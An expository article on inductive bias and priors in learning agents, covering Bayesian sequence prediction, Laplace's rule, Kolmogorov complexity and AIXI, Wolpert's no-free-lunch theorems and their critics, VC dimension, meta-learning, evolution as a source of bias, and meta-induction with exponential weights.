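# Inductive priors, no-free-lunch theorems and the limits of universal agents such as AIXI

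## What are a learning agent, a prior and an inductive bias?

Induction means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Scientists do it when they generalise from experiments, and a computer program does it when it learns from examples. Past observations never logically determine what comes next, so a learner has to favour some continuations of its data over others before it sees which one occurs. In machine learning, whatever produces this preference is called an inductive bias. A prior expresses the bias explicitly, as probabilities that the learner gives to its hypotheses before it has seen any data. Much of the theory concerns whether one prior could serve for every problem, and how a badly chosen prior harms a learner that must also act.

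### Predicting a sequence

In sequence prediction, a learner sees the beginning of a sequence and gives probabilities for the next item. The introductory dialogue in Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* uses the example 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29. Each number from the third on is the sum of the two before it, so the natural answer is 47, but a more complicated rule could fit the same seven numbers and then give a different continuation. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that sorting objects into classes is also a form of sequence prediction. The sequence lists the known objects, each followed by its class, and then the new object, whose class is the next item to predict.

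A hypothesis here is a rule that gives a probability to every possible next item after every possible beginning. The hypothesis class is the set of all hypotheses to which the learner gives any weight, and the prior consists of those weights, which add up to one. When data x arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior probability of a hypothesis H into its posterior probability, the learner's degree of belief in H after seeing x:

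P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x)

P(x | H) is the probability of the data x under hypothesis H. The denominator P(x), called the mixture, is the sum of P(x | H) × P(H) over every hypothesis in the class. The learner calculates the probability of a possible next item by dividing the mixture's probability for the data with that item added by its probability for the data alone.

Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s, and a learner considers two hypotheses: the machine prints each symbol at random with probability 1/2, or it is stuck and prints only 1s. The learner thinks a fault is unlikely, so it gives the stuck hypothesis a prior of 0.01 and the random one 0.99. The machine then prints ten 1s. This has probability 1 if the machine is stuck and 1/1,024 if it is random. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.01 for stuck and about 0.00097 for random, so the posterior probability that the machine is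 stuck is about 0.91. The learner's mixture of the two hypotheses now gives a probability of about 0.96 that the next symbol is 1.

If the learner had given the fault a prior of zero, no number of 1s would have raised it, because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it. If a hypothesis has a positive weight w, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, which limits how much worse the mixture can predict. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states this limit in terms of log loss, under which a predictor loses log(1/p) when it gave probability p to the item that then appeared. On any data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log(1/w). For the stuck machine, this is less than 7 bits, however long the sequence.

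### Two priors and ten 1s

Now suppose two agents watch such a machine without a short list of hypotheses. The uniform agent assigns prior probability 1/2ⁿ to each possible sequence of the first n bits. The Laplace agent assumes that each bit is independently 1 with some fixed but unknown probability θ, and it spreads its prior evenly over all values of θ between 0 and 1.

For a known θ, a sequence with s 1s and f 0s has probability θˢ(1−θ)ᶠ. Averaging this over all values of θ gives s! f! / (s+f+1)!, and dividing the result for s+1 by the result for s gives (s+1)/(n+2), where n is the number of items so far. This is the rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The two agents compare as follows:

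| Probability of | Uniform agent | Laplace agent |
|---|---|---|
| a 1 as the first item | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ten 1s in a row | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| eleven 1s in a row | 1/2,048 | 1/12 |
| a 1 after ten 1s | 1/2 | 11/12 |
| one particular sequence of five 1s and five 0s | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 |

Both agents apply Bayes' rule correctly. After ten 1s, the uniform agent has ruled out all but one of the 1,024 possible beginnings of length ten. But half of the remaining sequences continue with a 1 and half with a 0, all with equal weight, so it still assigns probability 1/2 to the next item being a 1. Its prediction would be the same after thirty 1s. In *Inductive prior*, Yudkowsky reserves that term for a state of belief that is conducive to learning once evidence arrives. Laplace's prior qualifies, but the uniform prior over sequences does not.

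The word "uniform" can mislead unless we say what the prior is uniform over. Laplace's prior is uniform over the possible values of θ, whereas the other prior is uniform over sequences, which amounts to certainty that θ is exactly 1/2.

An urn example in Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* shows how much depends on that decision. An urn holds ten balls, and the first three draws, without replacement, are all red. A learner who knew beforehand that the urn held five red and five white balls gives the next red a probability of 2/7. A learner who knew only that each ball had received its colour independently, with one unknown chance of red spread evenly between 0 and 1, gives it 4/5. Before the first draw, both gave red a probability of 1/2 on every draw, but the same three balls lower the first learner's estimate and raise the second's because the two learners assigned different probabilities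 to whole sequences of draws. A learner's prior over sequences fixes in advance how it will respond to every possible sequence, and in this sense learning only conditions the prior on more data without changing it.

In the last row of the table, the Laplace agent predicts patternless data somewhat worse than the uniform agent does, because Laplace's prior gives more probability to lopsided sequences and therefore less to balanced ones. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that a stronger bias speeds up learning only if it favours sequences that actually occur. Otherwise the agent learns more slowly, not at all, or in the wrong direction.

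Another limit of Laplace's prior is that it spreads belief over a continuous range, so every single value of θ, including θ = 1, has zero probability. After a long run of 1s, the Laplace agent will therefore give a high probability to another 1, but it can never come to believe the law that the machine always prints 1s. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a repair that puts half the prior on θ = 1 and spreads only the other half. After ten 1s, the law then has a posterior probability of 11/12. But the designer has to choose which law to favour, and it is not obvious why "always 1" should receive such a weight when "exactly half 1s" or "one third 1s" does not.

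### Bias without probabilities

Many learning programs contain no prior but can still have an inductive bias. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995). By this definition the uniform agent has no bias, since it never prefers one consistent continuation to another, but the Laplace agent has one. In a later textbook, cited in Yudkowsky's essay, Mitchell describes a program's bias as the assumptions that must be added to the data for its outputs to follow by deduction. For example, a program that sees one white swan and predicts that the next will be white needs the assumption that all swans have the same colour.

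A program that fits a straight line to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) predicts the value 4 at x = 4. The curve y = x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3) passes through the same three points but gives 10 at x = 4. The program cannot select this curve because its hypothesis class contains only lines, and that restriction is its bias. A nearest-neighbour program stores its examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar stored one, without fitting a formula. Its bias consists of the assumption that similar cases share a label and the measure of similarity that its designer chose.

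Testing on fresh data does not remove the need for such a choice. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who proposes hypotheses one after another and checks each on held-out data. This procedure has no explicit prior, but the statistician's choice of which hypotheses to propose introduces a bias. If the statistician instead drew functions at random from all those that fit the original data until one passed the test, that function would still do no better than chance on cases outside the original and test data.

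### From predicting to acting

An agent chooses actions as well as making predictions. The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes this model as a loop. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. In a video game, an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), the actions are the control inputs, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the reward is the change in the score.

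The history is the record of all past actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. These probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on the agent's future actions. An environment plays the same role as a hypothesis in sequence prediction.

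Over an unlimited future the rewards could add up to infinity, and policies would then be hard to compare. Discounting prevents this. Each time step t receives a weight γₜ that is zero or positive, and the weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy in an environment, from step t on, is the expected weighted reward divided by the weights that remain:

V = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

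If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value. Suppose each weight is 0.9 times the one before. A policy that receives 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5. A policy that receives nothing for five steps and 1 at every step after that has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so it is better. If the factor is 0.8, the second policy's value falls to about 0.33 and the first policy is better. If all weights are zero after some step m, the agent has a finite lifetime, and rewards after step m don't affect the value.

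A Bayesian agent does not know its environment, so it holds a prior over a class of environments, forms their mixture, and follows a policy that has the highest value in that mixture. The mathematics is close to that of prediction, but a predictor sees the next item whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only what follows from the actions it takes. The agent must therefore balance exploitation, which means collecting rewards it already knows how to get, against exploration, which means trying actions whose results it does not know. Leike notes that exploration gives up immediate rewards and can lead into traps the agent cannot escape, although it may bring more reward in the long run.

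### Programs as hypotheses

The largest hypothesis classes in this theory consist of everything a computer program can express. A function is computable if some program works out its value for every input in a finite number of steps. The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure.

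A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. It takes a description of the other machine and that machine's input, and produces the output the other machine would have produced. An interpreter for a programming language does the same on an ordinary computer. There are infinitely many universal machines, just as there are many programming languages, and the theory is defined relative to one of these machines, fixed as the reference machine.

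The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain them more or less in full. The measure depends on the machine, since a programming language could be designed to print any chosen string with a very short program.

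Most strings resemble the random digits because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The uniform agent therefore assigns almost all of its probability to sequences with hardly any pattern. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, instead maximises expected discounted reward under a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment and usually more to those with short programs.

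## Why can no agent learn without assumptions?

An old philosophical argument and several modern theorems show that no learning method can be sure to beat guessing without making assumptions. This is a problem for a designer who has no reason to prefer one prior to another. Researchers still disagree about what the theorems imply for the algorithms in everyday use.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

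The Scottish philosopher David Hume posed the problem of induction in the eighteenth century. He argued that anyone who infers the future from the past relies on the principle that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, reconstruct in two steps his argument that this principle cannot be justified. Pure logic cannot prove it, because a world whose regularities break down tomorrow contains no contradiction. Experience cannot support it without circularity, because inferring from nature's past uniformity that it will stay uniform already assumes the principle. On Hume's argument, logic alone does not show even that inductive predictions will probably succeed.

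In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the principle would not be enough even if we had it. Suppose we choose a future time t and call an object "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the data perfectly fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first generalization implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

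The objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a time depends on the language in which one starts. Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to objects examined before t if they are blue, and to all other objects if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green": an object is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or if it is not examined before t and is bleen. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that we must choose the respects in which the future resembles the past before we can use induction, and that we cannot use induction to justify this choice.

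### Counting the possible worlds

When there are finitely many possible worlds, Hume's first step reduces to counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the previous days alone, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. A prediction algorithm makes a guess for each of seven possible records of past days: the empty record on the first day, T or N on the second, and TT, TN, NT or NN on the third. With two possible guesses for each record, there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

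The table below shows two of them. Both predict T on the first day. After that, the copying algorithm predicts the previous day's result, and the contrary algorithm predicts the opposite.

| History | Errors of the copying algorithm | Errors of the contrary algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

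Each of the 128 algorithms makes no errors in one of the eight histories, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. Its error rates in these histories are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 respectively. This is because, for any given algorithm, each history produces a different pattern of right and wrong predictions. The algorithm's first prediction, and whether it was right, show what happened on the first day. That result determines the second prediction, and whether that was right shows what happened on the second day, and so on. Each of the eight possible patterns therefore belongs to exactly one history. One pattern contains no errors, three contain one, three contain two and one contains three.

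If we give the eight histories equal weight, every algorithm has an average error of 1/2. This is also true of algorithms that give probabilities, if the error of a prediction is the probability it gave to the result that did not occur. An algorithm whose probabilities stay near 1/2 does very well or very badly on fewer histories, but its average error is still 1/2.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a general version for functions. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and the learner has seen its values at m of them. The function could take any of the k values at each remaining input, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. If we also fix the value at one unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions remain, whichever value we choose. Each of the k values is therefore correct for exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data. The learner's method makes no difference, because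 all these functions produce the same training data and therefore the same prediction.

Their example uses arithmetic modulo 19, in which every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 19. The inputs and the values are the numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)? There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess the line f(x) = x, which gives 0. The cubic

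f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11)

also passes through the three points, and it gives 9.

The cubic belongs to a hypothesis class no larger than the class of lines. There are 19² = 361 lines. Multiplied out, the cubic begins with x³ − 4x², and exactly 361 polynomials consist of those two terms plus a line. Statisticians usually advise distrusting the cubic because it also belongs to the class of polynomials of degree three or less, which has 19⁴ = 130,321 members and is therefore likely to contain something that fits a few points by accident. A learner restricted to lines will do well if the true function is the simple line and badly if it is the cubic, while the reverse holds for a learner restricted to the other class of 361. That class looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues chose it after seeing the data, but its size gives no reason to reject it. A preference for low degree is not safe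 in general either, because it would fail badly on the simple function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten.

If we multiply the product (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) by a constant c before adding it to x, the result passes through the three points for every c from 0 to 18. At x = 0, these 19 polynomials give 19 different answers, one for each possible value. So even a learner who knows that the true function has degree three or less learns nothing about f(0) from the three points. If the learner also assumes that the degree is at most one, the points determine f(0).

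### Averaging over all targets

Real data are often noisy, so the same input can have different labels on different occasions. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved a no-free-lunch theorem that covers this case for supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives labelled examples and returns a classifier, a rule that gives a label to every input. The theorem uses off-training-set error, the probability that the classifier mislabels a new example whose input was not in the training data. An algorithm therefore gets no credit for memorising the examples.

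Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a version of the theorem with two labels, 0 and 1, in which each input x has its own probability pₓ of receiving the label 1. Inputs may occur with any frequencies. If we average over all possible worlds by letting each pₓ vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, every algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on inputs outside the training data. This is because pₓ for such an input averages 1/2 and is unrelated to anything the learner has seen, so either label is wrong half the time. Inputs in the training data are different because their earlier labels carry information about their own pₓ.

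Wolpert (1996) shows in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error on inputs outside the training set for "as many" targets as B does. A target is the true relation between inputs and labels. Wolpert puts "as many" in quotation marks because the count weights each win by its size.

Wolpert's best-known example concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. The user sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and counts its errors on the part set aside. The user usually repeats this with different parts, then selects the candidate with the fewest total errors. Anti-cross-validation instead selects the candidate with the most. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who consider the same candidates,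 one using cross-validation and the other anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's whole procedure turns training data into a classifier, so it counts as a learning algorithm, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that the two do equally well on average over all targets.

The result depends on how we score errors. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that it holds for zero-one loss, which counts each mistake as 1 and each correct label as 0, but that some algorithms are better than others under quadratic loss. For instance, if the labels are fair coin flips, a forecaster who always gives probability 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4, while one who always announces the same label with certainty averages 1/2. But the first forecaster does better only by hedging, and its forecasts contain no information about the labels.

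### Are all algorithms equivalent?

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The main objection is that this average already assumes a world in which nobody can learn. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, the seen examples carry no information about those labels, so every method does equally badly. The uniform agent of the previous section is in the same position. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early reply by R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, who in 1995 called such a world "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

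As in the previous section, more than one distribution can be called "uniform", and complete ignorance gives us no reason to choose one over another. Laplace's prior for the oatmeal is also uniform, but over the unknown chance of a tasty bowl instead of over histories. It gives the histories TTT and NNN probability 1/4 each, and the other six 1/12 each. The copying algorithm now has an expected error of about 0.39, and the contrary algorithm about 0.61.

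Wolpert has answers to this objection, and some of them are strong. He does not believe that the real world resembles a uniform distribution over targets, and he never claimed that algorithms perform equally well in practice. He uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms. For any prior P over targets, the expected performance of an algorithm is

the sum over all targets f of P(f) × (performance of the algorithm on f).

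One factor depends only on the world and the other only on the algorithm, so an algorithm does well to the extent that the two match. A critic who observes only that the real world is not uniform has therefore not shown which algorithm does well. Suppose the cook alternates between good and bad oatmeal. This world is highly regular, but after the first day the copying algorithm is always wrong and the contrary algorithm is always right. Anyone defending the copying algorithm has to say which regularities the world has.

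Wolpert also averages an algorithm's performance over all possible priors instead of fixing one. In the oatmeal example, a prior consists of eight weights that add up to one. If we average over all such sets of weights, each history receives 1/8 by symmetry, so every algorithm again has an average error of 1/2. Wolpert takes this to mean that for every prior that favours algorithm A over algorithm B there is, suitably weighted, another that favours B. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular algorithm is better.

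Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the higher-level average is another uniform distribution, this time over priors, and needs justification as much as the original. They also ask what a probability distribution over possible worlds is supposed to describe. If it describes a rational person's beliefs, making it uniform relies on the idea that ignorance obliges us to consider all possibilities equally likely, which philosophers and statisticians have long given up. If it describes a physical chance, somebody would have to explain what process draws worlds at random and why it draws them uniformly. They point out that Wolpert made a weaker claim in 1992, that we cannot rule out a completely random world by reasoning alone. This is correct, but it shows only that all algorithms might be equivalent.

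Both sides accept that preferring one algorithm requires some assumption about the world. The reply succeeds against the stronger conclusion that all algorithms are equal, because having no reason to prefer one is not a reason to call them equal. Calling them equal also requires weights for the possible worlds, which the theorem does not supply.

### A worst-case theorem without the average

The need for assumptions survives even if we reject every distribution over worlds. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove this in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, as Theorem 5.1, and Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked version of the proof. Take any algorithm that learns to assign one of two labels, and let the number m of training examples be less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution of labelled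 examples with two properties:

- Some classifier makes no errors on it at all.
- With probability at least 1/7 over the random choice of training data, the algorithm returns a classifier with an error of at least 1/8.

The theorem uses the standard definition of error, the probability of mislabelling a new example, whether or not its input occurred in training. It therefore does not depend on Wolpert's measure, which counts only inputs absent from training.

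The proof starts with any 2m equally likely inputs and considers every way of labelling them. A training set of m examples leaves at least m of the inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings form pairs that differ only there. Both members of a pair produce the same training data, so the algorithm makes the same prediction for both and is wrong for exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, its error at that input is 1/2. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error overall is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must give an expected error no lower than this average, so the algorithm has an expected error of 1/4 or more on that labelling.

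The constants 1/7 and 1/8 follow from the expected error of at least 1/4. Let q be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 otherwise, so its expected value is at most q + (1−q)/8. This can reach 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7. If there are more than k times as many inputs as training examples, the same proof gives an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is close to that of random guessing when k is large.

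The proof averages over all labellings only to show that a bad one exists, and the conclusion doesn't mention the average. This fits Wolpert's description of the uniform distribution as a tool. The conclusion is weaker than his because it leaves open whether one algorithm is better than another in most worlds, or even in every world where the two differ. Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarise the result as saying that no data-only algorithm is universal. A data-only algorithm takes only data as input, and a universal one would do well wherever some other data-only algorithm does well.

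In some settings, no learning algorithm is best even though some are clearly better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gordon Belot's results on predicting infinite binary sequences, which show that, under several definitions of success, for every computable method there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more.

Restricting the world to computable sequences does not produce a universal method either, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. For any computable method that predicts the next bit, we can build a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the method's prediction, so the method is always wrong. The sequence is still computable, because a program can run the method and reverse its output. A second method that does this predicts every bit correctly.

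### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to algorithms that take only data as input, while many standard algorithms also take what they call a model, a hypothesis class that the user chooses and that carries the inductive bias. A Bayesian learner, for example, produces no output until somebody supplies a prior. We can then prove results about whether an algorithm makes good use of the model it receives.

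The simplest case is empirical risk minimisation. The user supplies a finite class F of classifiers and n training examples, and the algorithm returns a classifier from F that makes the fewest errors on the examples. If the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and future cases come from the same distribution, then

expected error ≤ lowest error of any classifier in F + √(log|F| / 2n),

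where |F| is the number of classifiers in F and log is the natural logarithm. This holds for every such distribution. With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.026. It depends only on the logarithm of the size of the class, so even very large classes can give useful guarantees. By the same mathematics, an algorithm that returns the classifier with the most training errors ends up within 0.026 of the worst classifier in F, or even closer to it.

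Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse a simple form in which m candidate algorithms train on the first half of n examples and the user picks the one with the fewest errors on the second half. The chosen algorithm's expected error exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(log m / n). Suppose there are 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, and that after training on the first half, the best candidate has an expected error of 10% and the worst has 40%. Cross-validation then has an expected error of at most about 12%, while anti-cross-validation has an expected error of at least about 38%.

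This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, by which the two methods do equally well on average. The guarantees count all inputs while his theorem counts only unseen ones, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this difference is often too small to explain the conflict. For example, if each input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and there are fewer than a million examples, the two measures differ by less than about one in a million on average.

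The better explanation is that the guarantees only ensure that the learner does almost as well as the best candidate. If all labels are random, every candidate has an error of about 1/2, so it makes little difference which one the learner picks. When all labellings of a large set of inputs count equally, almost all of them are like this for any given set of candidates, so the guarantees remain true but are useless.

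The guarantees also limit how the two methods can differ in any single world. In the example with 100 candidates, anti-cross-validation can have the lower expected error only if the errors of the best and worst candidates are within about 0.043 of each other, so its advantage is always smaller than 0.043. Cross-validation can win by far more. Wolpert's balance is therefore compatible with rare large wins for cross-validation and many tiny ones for anti-cross-validation. Wolpert suggests that such "head-to-head" differences might one day justify the general preference for cross-validation. They already give anyone who mainly wants to avoid large losses a reason to prefer it, whatever the probabilities of the different worlds, but someone who wants the best expected result still needs a prior over worlds.

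Wolpert also objects that these guarantees hold the target fixed and average over the training sets that might have occurred. A user has one training set and does not know the target, so the relevant quantity is the expected error given that training set. Deriving that error from the guarantee requires a prior over targets. The disagreement here is the old one between Bayesian statisticians, who want probabilities given the observed data, and frequentists, who want procedures that work well over repeated samples. A Bayesian will agree with Wolpert on this point, but will also have a prior, and relative to that prior Bayesian updating is the best available method.

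### How restrictive must a model be?

Learning theory gives an exact answer for two-label problems. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) uses this answer to explain why simple models have an advantage. A hypothesis class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a classifier for every possible labelling of that set. The class's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

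The class of classifiers that label all numbers below some cut-off 1 and the rest 0 has a VC dimension of one, although there are infinitely many cut-offs. These classifiers can label a single number either way, but given two numbers, they cannot label the smaller one 0 and the larger one 1. The class of classifiers that label the numbers inside some interval 1 and the rest 0 has a VC dimension of two. The class of all classifiers on an infinite set of inputs has an infinite VC dimension because it shatters sets of every size.

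The proof of the worst-case theorem requires only a set of 2m inputs that the class shatters, meaning that every labelling of the set is possible within the class. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so the theorem applies to it however many examples the learner receives. If the VC dimension is finite, empirical risk minimisation gets as close as desired to the best classifier in the class, with probability as close to one as desired, given a large enough sample. The sample size needed depends on the class but not on the distribution of examples.

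A smaller VC dimension therefore gives a better guarantee, but the guarantee is only relative to the best classifier in the class. If every classifier in the class is bad, the learner will reliably find a bad one. In the modulo-19 example, a learner restricted to lines would need few examples to find the best line, but no line comes close to the cubic. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory gives us a reason to choose the simplest class that we believe contains a good classifier, but that this belief has to come from prior knowledge.

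### What remains of Hume's problem

This way of justifying algorithms resembles a reply to Hume that Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but they need not all share the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A doctor and an astronomer can each rely on specific beliefs about their own subject. The circle in Hume's argument then becomes a regress, in which each assumption rests on an earlier inference with its own assumptions. Okasha finds this less troubling than having all of science depend on a single untestable principle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this reply settles the matter.

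They also concede that some assumptions remain outside the model. The guarantees for cross-validation require future cases to come from the same distribution as past ones, which is a limited form of Hume's uniformity of nature. Some algorithms also do not separate neatly into a method and a model. A nearest-neighbour program receives no explicit hypothesis class, and a neural network's training procedure contributes much of the bias.

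When an algorithm takes a model, the user has to defend the choice, and the most natural defence is that similar models worked on earlier problems. That defence is itself an induction from past problems to the present one, so the same counting argument applies to it.

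## Can an agent learn its prior, or act without one?

A designer who cannot justify a prior by argument could let the agent acquire one from earlier problems or from evolution, or could give it a decision rule that uses no probabilities. Both approaches have produced theorems, but each still depends on an assumption about the world.

### Learning to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means using earlier problems to choose the inductive bias for the next one. A learner that has met many straight-line relations might start to expect straight lines. Ebtekar and colleagues work out the counting argument for meta-learning. Suppose N problems arrive one after another, and each is one of the kⁿ functions that assign one of k values to each of n inputs. After the learner has seen the first m functions in full, the series can be completed in k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ⁿ ways, and each of the kⁿ functions comes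 next in equally many of them.

The proof numbers every function. It treats each problem as a single input and the number of its function as the value at that input. The series becomes one function with N inputs and kⁿ possible values, so the earlier count applies unchanged. For example, two inputs and the labels 0 and 1 give four functions. If the first two of three problems had the label 1 everywhere, four series remain, one for each function the third problem could have.

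Learners carry lessons from one problem to the next only because their priors connect the problems. Suppose a factory makes machines that print 0s and 1s. Each machine either repeats its first symbol for ever or prints every symbol at random with probability 1/2. One learner believes that all the machines are of the same kind and gives each kind a probability of 1/2. Another believes that a separate coin flip decided each machine's kind. At the start, the two hold identical beliefs about any single machine. The first machine then prints ten 1s, and a second machine prints a 0. The first learner now gives a probability of 0.999 that the second machine's next symbol is also 0, while the second learner gives 0.75. The first learner reached its prediction by conditioning a prior that covered both machines from the start, not by acquiring a new prior for machines.

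### Evolution as a source of bias

Animals are born with biases that they did not learn themselves, so perhaps evolution learned them, starting from true ignorance. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with a toy model that reuses their arithmetic modulo 19. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Every day, all the creatures receive the same input x, and only those that output x survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. The test is whether the survivors do better than chance on a new input on the fourth day.

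If the population began with all functions equally common, then by the earlier count only one survivor in 19 gives the right answer on the fourth day. Selection here works exactly like Bayes' rule, with the initial population as the prior and the survivors as the posterior.

A small departure from uniformity changes this. Suppose that one creature in a million computes f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. Three days of selection raise the share that computes f(x) = x to only about 0.7%, because one in 6,859 of the others also survives. But after six days with different inputs, that share is about 98%, and about 98% of the remaining creatures survive the seventh day.

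Ebtekar and colleagues expect real populations to start far from uniform. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that a small circuit can compute occur more often than others. On this account, the first bias came from physics and chemistry. That may explain why living things learn well, but it gives a designer no independent reason to expect the same bias to suit a new problem.

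### Following the methods that have predicted best

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends induction without relying on a prior over worlds. He builds on Hans Reichenbach's argument from the 1930s that induction succeeds whenever any method does. Reichenbach thought that no method can succeed unless an event has a limiting frequency, and if it has one, a rule that projects the observed frequency will eventually get close to it. But Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, recalls the objection that a sequence without a limiting frequency can still have a pattern that another method predicts perfectly. In the sequence 1, 00, 1111, 00000000 and so on, the share of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, but every digit is predictable because each run is twice as long as the last.

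Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, therefore applies induction to methods instead of events, and calls this meta-induction. In each round, every method in a finite pool predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1. The learner sees these predictions before making its own. Once the event occurs, each prediction receives a loss between 0 and 1. A method is accessible if the learner can see its predictions and past record. The pool may contain statistical rules, astrologers or supposed clairvoyants. Schurz tries to show only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best accessible method, whatever happens, and not that it will predict well.

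Copying the method with the best record so far does not achieve this. Suppose the pool contains "always 0" and "always 1", the learner copies "always 0" when they are tied, and every event is the opposite of what the learner predicts. The learner first predicts 0 and sees a 1. It then switches to "always 1" and sees a 0, so the two methods are tied again. After 1,000 rounds the learner has made 1,000 errors, while each method in the pool has made 500.

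The learner can avoid this by averaging. The exponential-weights rule gives each method the weight exp(−η × its total loss so far), where the learning rate η is a positive number, and predicts the weighted average of all the predictions. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi proved a bound for this rule in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates. For N methods and n rounds,

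learner's total loss ≤ total loss of the best method + (ln N)/η + ηn/8.

It holds for every sequence of events if the loss function is convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average loss of the individual predictions. Squared error and absolute error are both convex.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at N and ends no lower than the final weight of the best method, exp(−η × its total loss). Each round multiplies the sum by at most exp(−η × the learner's loss in that round + η²/8). The lower limit on the sum therefore limits the learner's total loss, and taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

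The sum of the last two terms is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / n), where it equals √((n/2) ln N). With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and the excess loss is at most about 34 units. If the best method loses 200 units, the learner loses at most about 234. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of N, using a million methods would raise the limit on excess loss only to about 83 units.

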